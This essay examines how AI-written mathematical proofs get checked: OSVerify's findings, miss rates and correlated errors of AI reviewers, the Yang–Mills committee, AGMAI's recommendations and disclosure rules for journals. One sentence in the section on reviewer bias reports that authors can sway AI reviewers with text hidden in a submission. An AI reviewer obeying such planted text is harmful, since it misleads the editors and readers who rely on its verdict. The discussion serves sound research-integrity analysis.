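Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify on eleven OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its field. It found a nontrivial mistake in every one. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, and human experts confirmed that they were real. Reassuringly, all the main conclusions survived revision, but eleven papers is a small sample. Even if a quarter of such papers had a fatal error, a sample of eleven would contain none about 4 per cent of the time. The result also covers only the errors that OSVerify could find. The system has also found mistakes in human work, including papers published in leading journals.

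*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* gives the full history of Q. Tang's manuscript, the one mentioned earlier whose repair left another fatal error. Tang was using AI to prove Joel Kamnitzer's 2022 conjecture that two ways of building a basis in representation theory give the same result. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof and OpenAI's coding agent Codex reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error, which GPT-6 Pro repaired. Three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong before OSVerify found another fatal error. If Tang had stopped after those three reviews, a journal would have received a false proof that ChatGPT and Codex had reviewed four times between them.

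The third case is the paper by Chi and colleagues on the Manin constant, a number attached to certain elliptic curves. Manin had conjectured about 55 years earlier that it is always 1 or −1. Chi ran twelve independent checks of a draft with Codex and Claude Opus 5.5, and none reported a mistake. Liu then ran OSVerify on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than the one Codex was using. OSVerify found a false claim that a certain series always has rational coefficients, even for curves defined over a larger number system. The mistake affected three places in the draft, and OSVerify suggested a fix. A later run on GPT-6 Astra found no other mistakes.

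These examples may be favourably selected. Shurui Liu helped to build OSVerify, co-wrote the Manin paper, and wrote the notes that describe Tang's case. A tool's developers would naturally report successes like these, and a list of confirmed mistakes doesn't show how many false alarms people had to check to find them.

### Why twelve approvals can mean little

If each of the twelve checks had an independent 50 per cent chance of catching the false claim, all twelve would miss it about once in 4,000 times. Even with a 20 per cent chance each, all twelve would miss it only about 7 per cent of the time. So each check probably had very little chance of catching this error, or the checks tended to miss the same errors.

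Suppose a model can detect only half of all fatal errors, and each check finds a detectable error 80 per cent of the time. One check then finds 40 per cent of all fatal errors. Twelve checks find nearly all the detectable ones, which are still only 50 per cent of the total. The last eleven checks therefore add only ten percentage points to the detection rate, though twelve approvals in a row look much more convincing than one.

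Different models may share blind spots too, because they learn from much the same texts. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which nine AI judges agreed so often in their mistakes that they were worth about two independent ones. A standard formula makes sense of this. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, then n judges are worth

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Nine judges are worth two when ρ is about 0.44. With that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.3.

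Nie and colleagues saw the same levelling off when they asked one model for up to 64 judgements of each proof. Most of the improvement came within the first few dozen judgements. More votes give a better estimate of how often the model objects to a proof, but they don't establish whether its objections are correct.

An AI reviewer may also be biased towards the paper it is reviewing. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite evidence that models prefer their own outputs, and that an author can influence them with text hidden in a submission. Eigner and colleagues don't count agreement between AI systems as evidence that a Lean statement matches the paper, because systems that misread the claim in the same way will also agree. They prefer to combine tools that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, such as a proof assistant and a numerical calculation, but warn that even independently written programs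 sometimes fail together.

Some mathematicians treat AI approval cautiously. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (2026) presents a proof that was developed with GPT-5.6 Sol and had passed two outside AI-assisted audits. Its author took agreement among the agents as a reason for further checking and still described the paper as a preliminary report that needed a human audit.

### How often AI reviewers are wrong

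Human reviewers' detection rates are known only from fields other than mathematics. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that in controlled trials in those fields, reviewers noticed between a quarter and a third of the errors that experimenters had planted in a manuscript, and training helped little. An AI reviewer's detection rate is much easier to measure, because it can be run on a hundred proofs already known to be correct or flawed.

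An AI reviewer can pass a wrong proof or reject a correct one. Either error rate means little without the other, since a reviewer that rejects everything never misses an error. Nie and colleagues allowed each method to reject at most 5 per cent of the correct proofs and measured how many wrong ones it caught. The table gives miss rates for gpt-oss-120b, calculated from their results.

| Wrong proofs that passed | Putnam competition | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
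|---|---|---|---|
| One judgement by the model | 100% | 45.6% | 100% |
| Vote of 16 judgements | 61.6% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| OSVerify | 29.6% | 15.3% | 42.0% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 10.4% | 16.8% | 37.7% |

Two entries in the first row are 100 per cent because a single judgement rejected too many correct proofs, and the only way to stay under the limit was to pass everything. OSVerify did much better than voting on all three sets, but it still missed 42 per cent of the wrong solutions to the research problems from First Proof.

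These numbers probably understate what the best current systems can do, since Nie and colleagues deliberately chose weak models to imitate problems beyond a model's ability. But the numbers also make the method look better than it is, because the researchers chose the cut-off for rejection using the same proofs they tested it on. The First Proof set had only 35 correct solutions, so "at most 5 per cent" meant rejecting no more than one.

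Smaller studies give a similar impression. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a step-by-step AI checker on 21 research-grade proofs that experts had already classified. It rejected all the invalid proofs but also failed to verify three of the valid ones, more than one in seven. In the study of Euclid's *Elements*, Li and colleagues asked experts to review the 29 proofs that the automated checks had flagged as wrong, and three turned out to be correct. The AI judge had compared them with a longer human proof and marked them wrong for omitting a case that the proposition didn't require.

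A reader needs to know how much a pass lowers the odds of a fatal error. If an AI reviewer misses 42 per cent of wrong proofs and passes 95 per cent of correct ones, a pass multiplies those odds by 0.42/0.95, or about 0.44. If 30 per cent of submissions are wrong, about 16 per cent of those that pass will be wrong. A human referee who caught 60 per cent of the errors would achieve a similar result but cost far more. A Lean check is much more reliable than either, provided someone has carefully compared the formal statement with the original.

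This benefit mostly disappears if the author has already run the same reviewer and fixed whatever it found. The journal would learn more from a reviewer the author hadn't used, especially one that works differently, such as the counterexample search in the MathArena study.

An objection from an AI reviewer is more useful to a referee than its approval, because the referee can check it. If the reviewer objects that a particular series need not have rational coefficients, a number theorist can probably check this in a few minutes, whatever they think of language models, and loses only that time if the objection is wrong. An approval gives the referee nothing specific to check, and they still have to decide which parts of the proof to read.

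## New procedures for publishing AI-written proofs

An author used to supply competence, checking, explanation and accountability. Lean and AI reviewers can do much of the checking that referees used to leave to authors, but they don't provide anyone who can explain the paper or answer for it. During 2026 mathematicians and physicists tried or proposed several other procedures, most of which restore one or two of those four things.

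### The committee on quantum Yang–Mills theory

Yang–Mills theories describe three of the four fundamental forces. Physicists have used them for decades without a proof that the quantum versions are mathematically well defined. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had found such a proof. 4gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists*, a blog post by a physicist turned science journalist, reports that OpenAI then took the proof to David Gross instead of posting it. Gross, a Nobel laureate who had made an important discovery about Yang–Mills theory, recruited four colleagues to help check it. Arthur Jaffe is a major figure in making such theories mathematically consistent, and Michael Douglas had followed progress on the problem for twenty years. The other two, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov, are mathematically strong physicists, but the blogger knew of no direct connection between their work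 and this problem.

OpenAI had announced more than one result. The *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* from KITP, the Californian physics institute where Gross works, also mentions quantum chromodynamics (the theory of quarks and the force between them) and completions of the Standard Model of particle physics. The committee started with pure Yang–Mills theory, which leaves out matter such as quarks.

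Because OpenAI had a Lean proof, the committee didn't need to search the argument for errors. On 3 November Douglas and colleagues reported that they were checking whether the Lean proof's definitions and statements were the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether it agreed with the informal proof. This seems the best use of the five experts' time, since very few people can tell whether a list of axioms describes Yang–Mills theory or something easier. The blogger had expected judging the axioms to be a social problem as well as a mathematical one, because specialists had long argued about which assumptions were acceptable.

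The theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak. Douglas and colleagues then wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They accepted that OpenAI had proved the existence of pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, and released the Lean code with their assessment. They also criticised OpenAI's material for not properly crediting the earlier work behind the construction, a fault that no proof checker would detect.

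Most of the controversy was about the weeks when outsiders could not see the proof. The day after the announcement, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a statement by the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent group of mathematicians. AGMAI said that understanding should develop in the open, with the same access for everyone. OpenAI had been waiting for the Lean version, which was now complete, so AGMAI saw no scientific reason for further delay. By 5 November, as Lausson (2026) reports in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, the committee hoped to publish the Lean code the following week, but the 1,147 pages of prose would come later.

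The committee eventually stopped withholding material, although it still sees value in checking first. It would like a group in its position to hold a proof for a short, fixed period, so that readers get the proof together with an account of what it establishes. Its members compare this to arXiv's moderators holding a submission for a few days. But they decided that the group applying such a policy shouldn't also set it, and that physicists should first discuss it openly, preferably through a professional society. On 25 November they released everything they still had from OpenAI, marked it as unassessed and listed the problems they already knew about.

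Holding the proof back did some good, because the first public version of the theorem would otherwise have been too weak to support the announcement. But outsiders might well have noticed the weakness too, as they noticed the error in one of OpenAI's First Proof attempts. Publishing a proof with an "unassessed" label warns readers and still lets everyone read it.

A committee like this restores competence. It also restores some accountability, because its members sign public statements, whereas a journal's referees are anonymous. But the members answer only for whether the theorem matches the announcement, not for every line of the 1,147 pages. They also can't yet explain the proof as an author would, though they plan meetings to help other people understand it. OpenAI chose the chair, which is awkward because authors don't normally choose their referees. Still, the committee wrote harder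 tests and complained about the missing credit, so it clearly didn't approve the work automatically.

The bigger problem is that such committees are slow. A month after the announcement, this one had finished with one submission. At one a month, the 372 families in OpenAI's October release would take it 31 years.

### Eighteen reports on ten results

The ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August received a much looser review. Volunteers, most of them mathematicians, contributed to a public collection of reports, which Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) summarise in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*. Sienicki and Sienicki aren't neutral, since they organised the project, wrote some of the reports, asked reviewers to follow their own review standard, and used AI to help write and check the summary. Their favourable verdict on the ten results is therefore weak evidence,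 but the collection shows how this kind of reviewing can go wrong.

It contains 18 assessments of individual chapters, including three of one chapter and only one each of three others. Some reviewers recalculated constants or worked through lemmas, while others mostly commented on the structure, the writing or the match with Lean. No reviewer found a confirmed error in a main result. Chapter 8 proves Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which limits the volume of certain convex shapes. One of its two reviewers recommended minor revisions, while the other wanted major ones because several analytic steps were too compressed to check.

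The two reviewers disagreed about this chapter, and Sienicki and Sienicki sensibly record its verification as incomplete rather than averaging their opinions. A journal would normally have asked for only one report, and if the first reviewer had written it, readers would never have heard of the second reviewer's doubts. OpenAI also supplied a Lean proof of the main result, so the doubt is mostly about the written argument, provided the formal statement matches the intended result.

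The most serious objection concerned Chapter 6, on quantum parallel repetition, and was the reviewers' mistake. A lemma in that chapter assumes that the average probability of failure over certain rounds is greater than some number δ. In the typeset paper, the symbol for failure is the symbol for success with a bar over it. Software that extracted the text from the PDF lost the bar, so the condition appeared to be about the probability of success. The objection was plausible for that altered condition, and one might even have constructed a counterexample. Sienicki and Sienicki withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page. The same error could occur whenever an AI reviewer is given extracted text, so an editor should check an objection against the original PDF before forwarding it to the author.

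Chapter 6 was also one of the chapters with only one assessment. Yuen, an obvious choice of referee, received the write-up a couple of days before it became public but was too busy to look at it.

Some of the better evidence for the results came from people who were not reviewing them. OpenAI had shown in Chapter 7 that finding the closest point of a lattice is computationally hard, even to within a factor of n^(1/400). Sienicki and Sienicki cite a later paper by Song that raises the factor to nearly n^(1/8). If Song's proof is correct, and both papers use the same definitions and assumptions, then OpenAI's conclusion holds even if its own proof has a flaw. But this kind of confirmation depends on somebody wanting to improve the theorem, and most theorems don't attract that interest.

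Public reports let a reader see what each reviewer checked, which a journal's acceptance does not. But under this procedure, a proof is checked competently only if a suitable person happens to volunteer.

### AGMAI's rules for AI companies

AGMAI began when OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, they formed an independent group instead. It has nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. Some mathematicians suspected the group still worked for OpenAI. Hairer (2026) replied in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that members take no money, that nobody from an AI company joins their discussions, and that they have signed nothing limiting what they may say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements.

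In September AGMAI asked mathematicians how AI companies should release their results, and received more than 600 replies. It then wrote recommendations that, according to AGMAI, a "clear plurality" supported. A plurality can be less than half, the respondents were self-selected, and the survey was about one OpenAI announcement. The recommendations are still better grounded than one committee's opinion.

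AGMAI first asks companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers can't use. For companies that continue anyway, its advice depends on whether anyone understands the result. If a mathematician fully understands a paper and is responsible for it, that person should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as mathematicians have always done, regardless of how much of the argument came from a model.

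If the people who prompted the model don't understand the result, the company should do much more:

- Search the literature for the ideas in the proof and cite whoever had them first, even if the model found them independently.
- Have a model rewrite the proof as a conventional paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements.
- Deposit the paper promptly in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, and that keeps a record of later changes.
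- Publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time it took and the estimated cost.
- Formalise the proof as far as possible, and say clearly what remains unformalised.
- Explain how it chose the problems, and how many comparable ones the model tried and failed to solve.
- Pay for the work of understanding the result, but let existing non-profit institutions decide how to spend the money.

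The number of failures would help a referee most, because nobody can work out a success rate from the successes alone. The formal proof should also come with a "challenge file", which contains the theorem with its proof left blank. A program called comparator then checks that the Lean proof proves exactly that theorem, so a referee can read the challenge file instead of the much longer proof.

AGMAI has good reason to want proofs rewritten, because raw model output can be almost incomprehensible. But a model that tidies a proof may also remove the awkwardness that would have made a specialist stop and think. AGMAI encourages companies to release the original output as well, and this should probably be compulsory for proofs that nobody understands.

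OpenAI only partly followed these recommendations when it released its 722 papers a week later. It used its own GitHub repository, and most of the papers had no Lean code. Xena warned in November that people should run certain tests before relying on AI-generated Lean code, and that nobody had yet done this systematically for the code in OpenAI's release. OpenAI's $5 million pledge through the Simons Foundation does fit AGMAI's last recommendation.

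The Association for Human Mathematics rejected the whole approach. In its statement on the release (AHM, 2026), it complained that OpenAI had claimed legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring AGMAI's first request. It called the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. A boycott would leave specialists more time for other papers, but the theorems are already public, and anyone who wants to use one would still need to know whether it is true.

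AGMAI's recommendations for papers that nobody understands also apply only to companies. They don't cover an individual who submits a chatbot's proof without being able to follow it, although journals probably receive far more AI-written papers from individuals than from OpenAI. When a mathematician says they fully understand a paper, AGMAI mostly takes their word for it. The talks help, because it is hard to answer specialists' questions about a proof you don't understand, but few of the thousands of papers that appear each month will get such a talk before a referee sees them.

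### Requiring a formal proof

Riehl's proposed norm would cover individuals too. She would not count AI-generated text as a proof unless a formal version comes with it. A person who can't vouch for a proof would then have to supply something the journal can check without trusting them. This would also move much of the work from the referee to the person submitting the proof. A few years ago that would have been impossible for most papers, but AI has made formalisation far faster.

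Formalising everything is still slow in some fields, which is presumably why AGMAI does not require it. AGMAI would accept a proof that is formal except for standard results the community already trusts. A journal could allow the same if the list of assumed results was short enough for a referee to look up each one. The referee would need to check these results strictly, because bad citations hid many of the failures in First Proof.

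Papers that mix human and AI-written proofs are harder to handle. On a strict reading of Riehl's norm, the seven AI-written proofs in the two-dimensional Yang–Mills–Higgs paper wouldn't count until somebody formalised them, even though the paper's human authors had carefully checked them. A lemma that a human author had written hastily and never checked would count. That seems backwards. The norm makes more sense if it applies only to arguments that no person has worked through.

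A formal proof also solves only the problem of checking the argument. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's, and the formal proof doesn't make the signatory any better at explaining the argument. Riehl's norm also depends on authors telling the journal truthfully which text came from AI, since an author who would rather not formalise a proof can claim to have written it.

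### Statements about AI use

Mathematicians broadly agree that authors should disclose how they used AI. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, released in June 2026, emphasises transparency, human responsibility, disclosure and independent verifiability. Silicon Reckoner's *mathematics is not rational really* reports that the International Mathematical Union's publishing committee quickly endorsed it, followed by the union as a whole. By the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia, two months after its release, the declaration had become something of a consensus. It is harder to decide what a journal should do when authors don't disclose their use of AI.

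Some publishers, including the London Mathematical Society, already have rules on AI use. De Bie (2026) reports in *On AI statements in mathematics papers* that Springer has told at least one editorial board it will require AI statements in all new submissions by the end of the year. arXiv threatens bans only for obvious carelessness, and many of the papers posted there don't mention AI.

De Bie found this by opening all 152 new papers in arXiv's classical analysis and representation theory categories from 14 to 18 September.

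| What the paper said about AI | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 | 55.9% |
| The authors used none | 6 | 3.9% |
| They used it only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| They used it for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |

De Bie thinks the last figure probably underestimates the actual use. The true share was between 35 per cent, if none of the 85 papers without a disclosure used AI for the mathematics, and 91 per cent, if all of them did. A referee who receives one of these papers can't tell much from the missing disclosure.

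De Bie also wrote individually to all 152 papers' authors and asked them to add a statement or improve the one they had. The 33 replies were pleasant, and several authors promised to add a statement. Some refused on principle to name the model they had used. Some of the replies were AI-generated, so an editor could not have learned much from a polite exchange of emails about what those authors understood.

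A vague requirement also accomplishes little. Kretschmer found that the SODA conference's rule on AI disclosure, though it looked sensible, had so many loopholes that it was "effectively useless". Authors who broke it wasted a great deal of reviewers' time and rarely faced consequences. Even among well-meaning authors, only a few gave enough detail to help a reviewer. Kretschmer therefore wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosures, and researchers to treat them as part of the research rather than an extra chore. He was surprised by how many colleagues opposed the idea.

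De Bie advises authors to name the model, say which sections, theorems or lemmas it worked on, and say whether it explored ideas, proved things or reviewed them, which might be enough detail. "We used AI for proofreading" is too vague, because checking the mathematics is very different from correcting the English. De Bie also wants authors to disclose any money or early access to models they get from AI companies. A referee who knows from such a statement that a model proved Lemma 12 can read it without assuming that an author worked it out by hand.

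These procedures work only if authors are honest, and dishonest authors may be more likely to submit unchecked proofs. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a journal receives 1,000 papers. People write 600 of them without AI, and 6 per cent of those are wrong. Another 300 come from authors who used AI, disclosed it and checked the result, and 3 per cent of those are wrong. The last 100 come from people who never read the proofs and didn't disclose the AI use, and 30 per cent of those are wrong. The error rate is then 3 per cent among papers that disclose AI use, but more than 9 per cent (66 out of 700) among papers that don't. A referee who spent extra time on the disclosed papers would be scrutinising the group with the lower error rate.

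If authors learn that admitting to AI use brings a slower and harsher review, fewer will admit to it. Journals should therefore not count the disclosure against the paper. They can use the disclosure to show referees where to look closely, for example at the lemmas that no one claims to have checked.

Disclosure is worth requiring even when journals can't reliably detect violations, because it restores some accountability. At present, an author who doesn't mention AI has often broken no rule. If every paper had to state whether AI was used, the same author would have to lie to hide it. An editor who later found out could reject or retract the paper without showing that the proof was wrong. Exposing the lie doesn't require software that recognises AI prose, because the editor can ask the author to explain the lemma they say they proved. But someone has to impose the penalty, and at SODA that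 rarely happened.

### Whether the origin of a proof should matter

Riehl's norm sets a separate standard for AI-written proofs. One objection is that a proof's validity doesn't depend on who produced it, and that editors can't apply a rule about origin if they can't discover the origin. Douglas and colleagues on the Yang–Mills committee similarly wanted a policy they could apply to anyone, not only OpenAI. They have since offered to look at other people's work on the same theory, but they have received several submissions and can't promise to review them all.

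A single standard for human and AI-written proofs is clearly right for deciding whether a theorem is true. Applying it to refereeing is harder, because referees have always read respected experts' papers less closely than newcomers'. If journals ignore where proofs come from and change nothing else, referees will read an AI-written paper under a respected name leniently, even though nobody has done the work that would justify it. Reading every paper as closely as a newcomer's would take far more referee hours than journals have.

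AGMAI's distinction between papers that somebody understands and papers that nobody does seems a better basis for a common rule. It applies equally to a model's output and to an argument that a human author took from a colleague's notes without understanding it. An editor can also test for understanding by asking a few questions, even when it is impossible to find out who or what wrote the text.

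A journal could apply the distinction to each part of a proof. For every lemma and theorem, the authors would name a person who has worked through the argument and will answer questions about it. Where nobody has, they would supply a formal proof and name the person who compared its statement with the one in the paper. Most human authors would only have to add a few lines, since they are supposed to have done the work already. The Yang–Mills–Higgs paper could keep its seven AI-written proofs as they are. Someone who had never read their own paper would have to formalise it, learn it or falsely claim to have worked through it. An editor would catch many of these false claims with half an hour of questions, a small fraction of the time refereeing takes.

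Papers that meet neither condition could go to the kind of repository that AGMAI describes, where readers can comment on a proof and posting it doesn't imply that an expert has approved it. This would be good enough for an AI company. But a young mathematician who needs journal publications to get a job would still have a reason to falsely claim to understand a proof.
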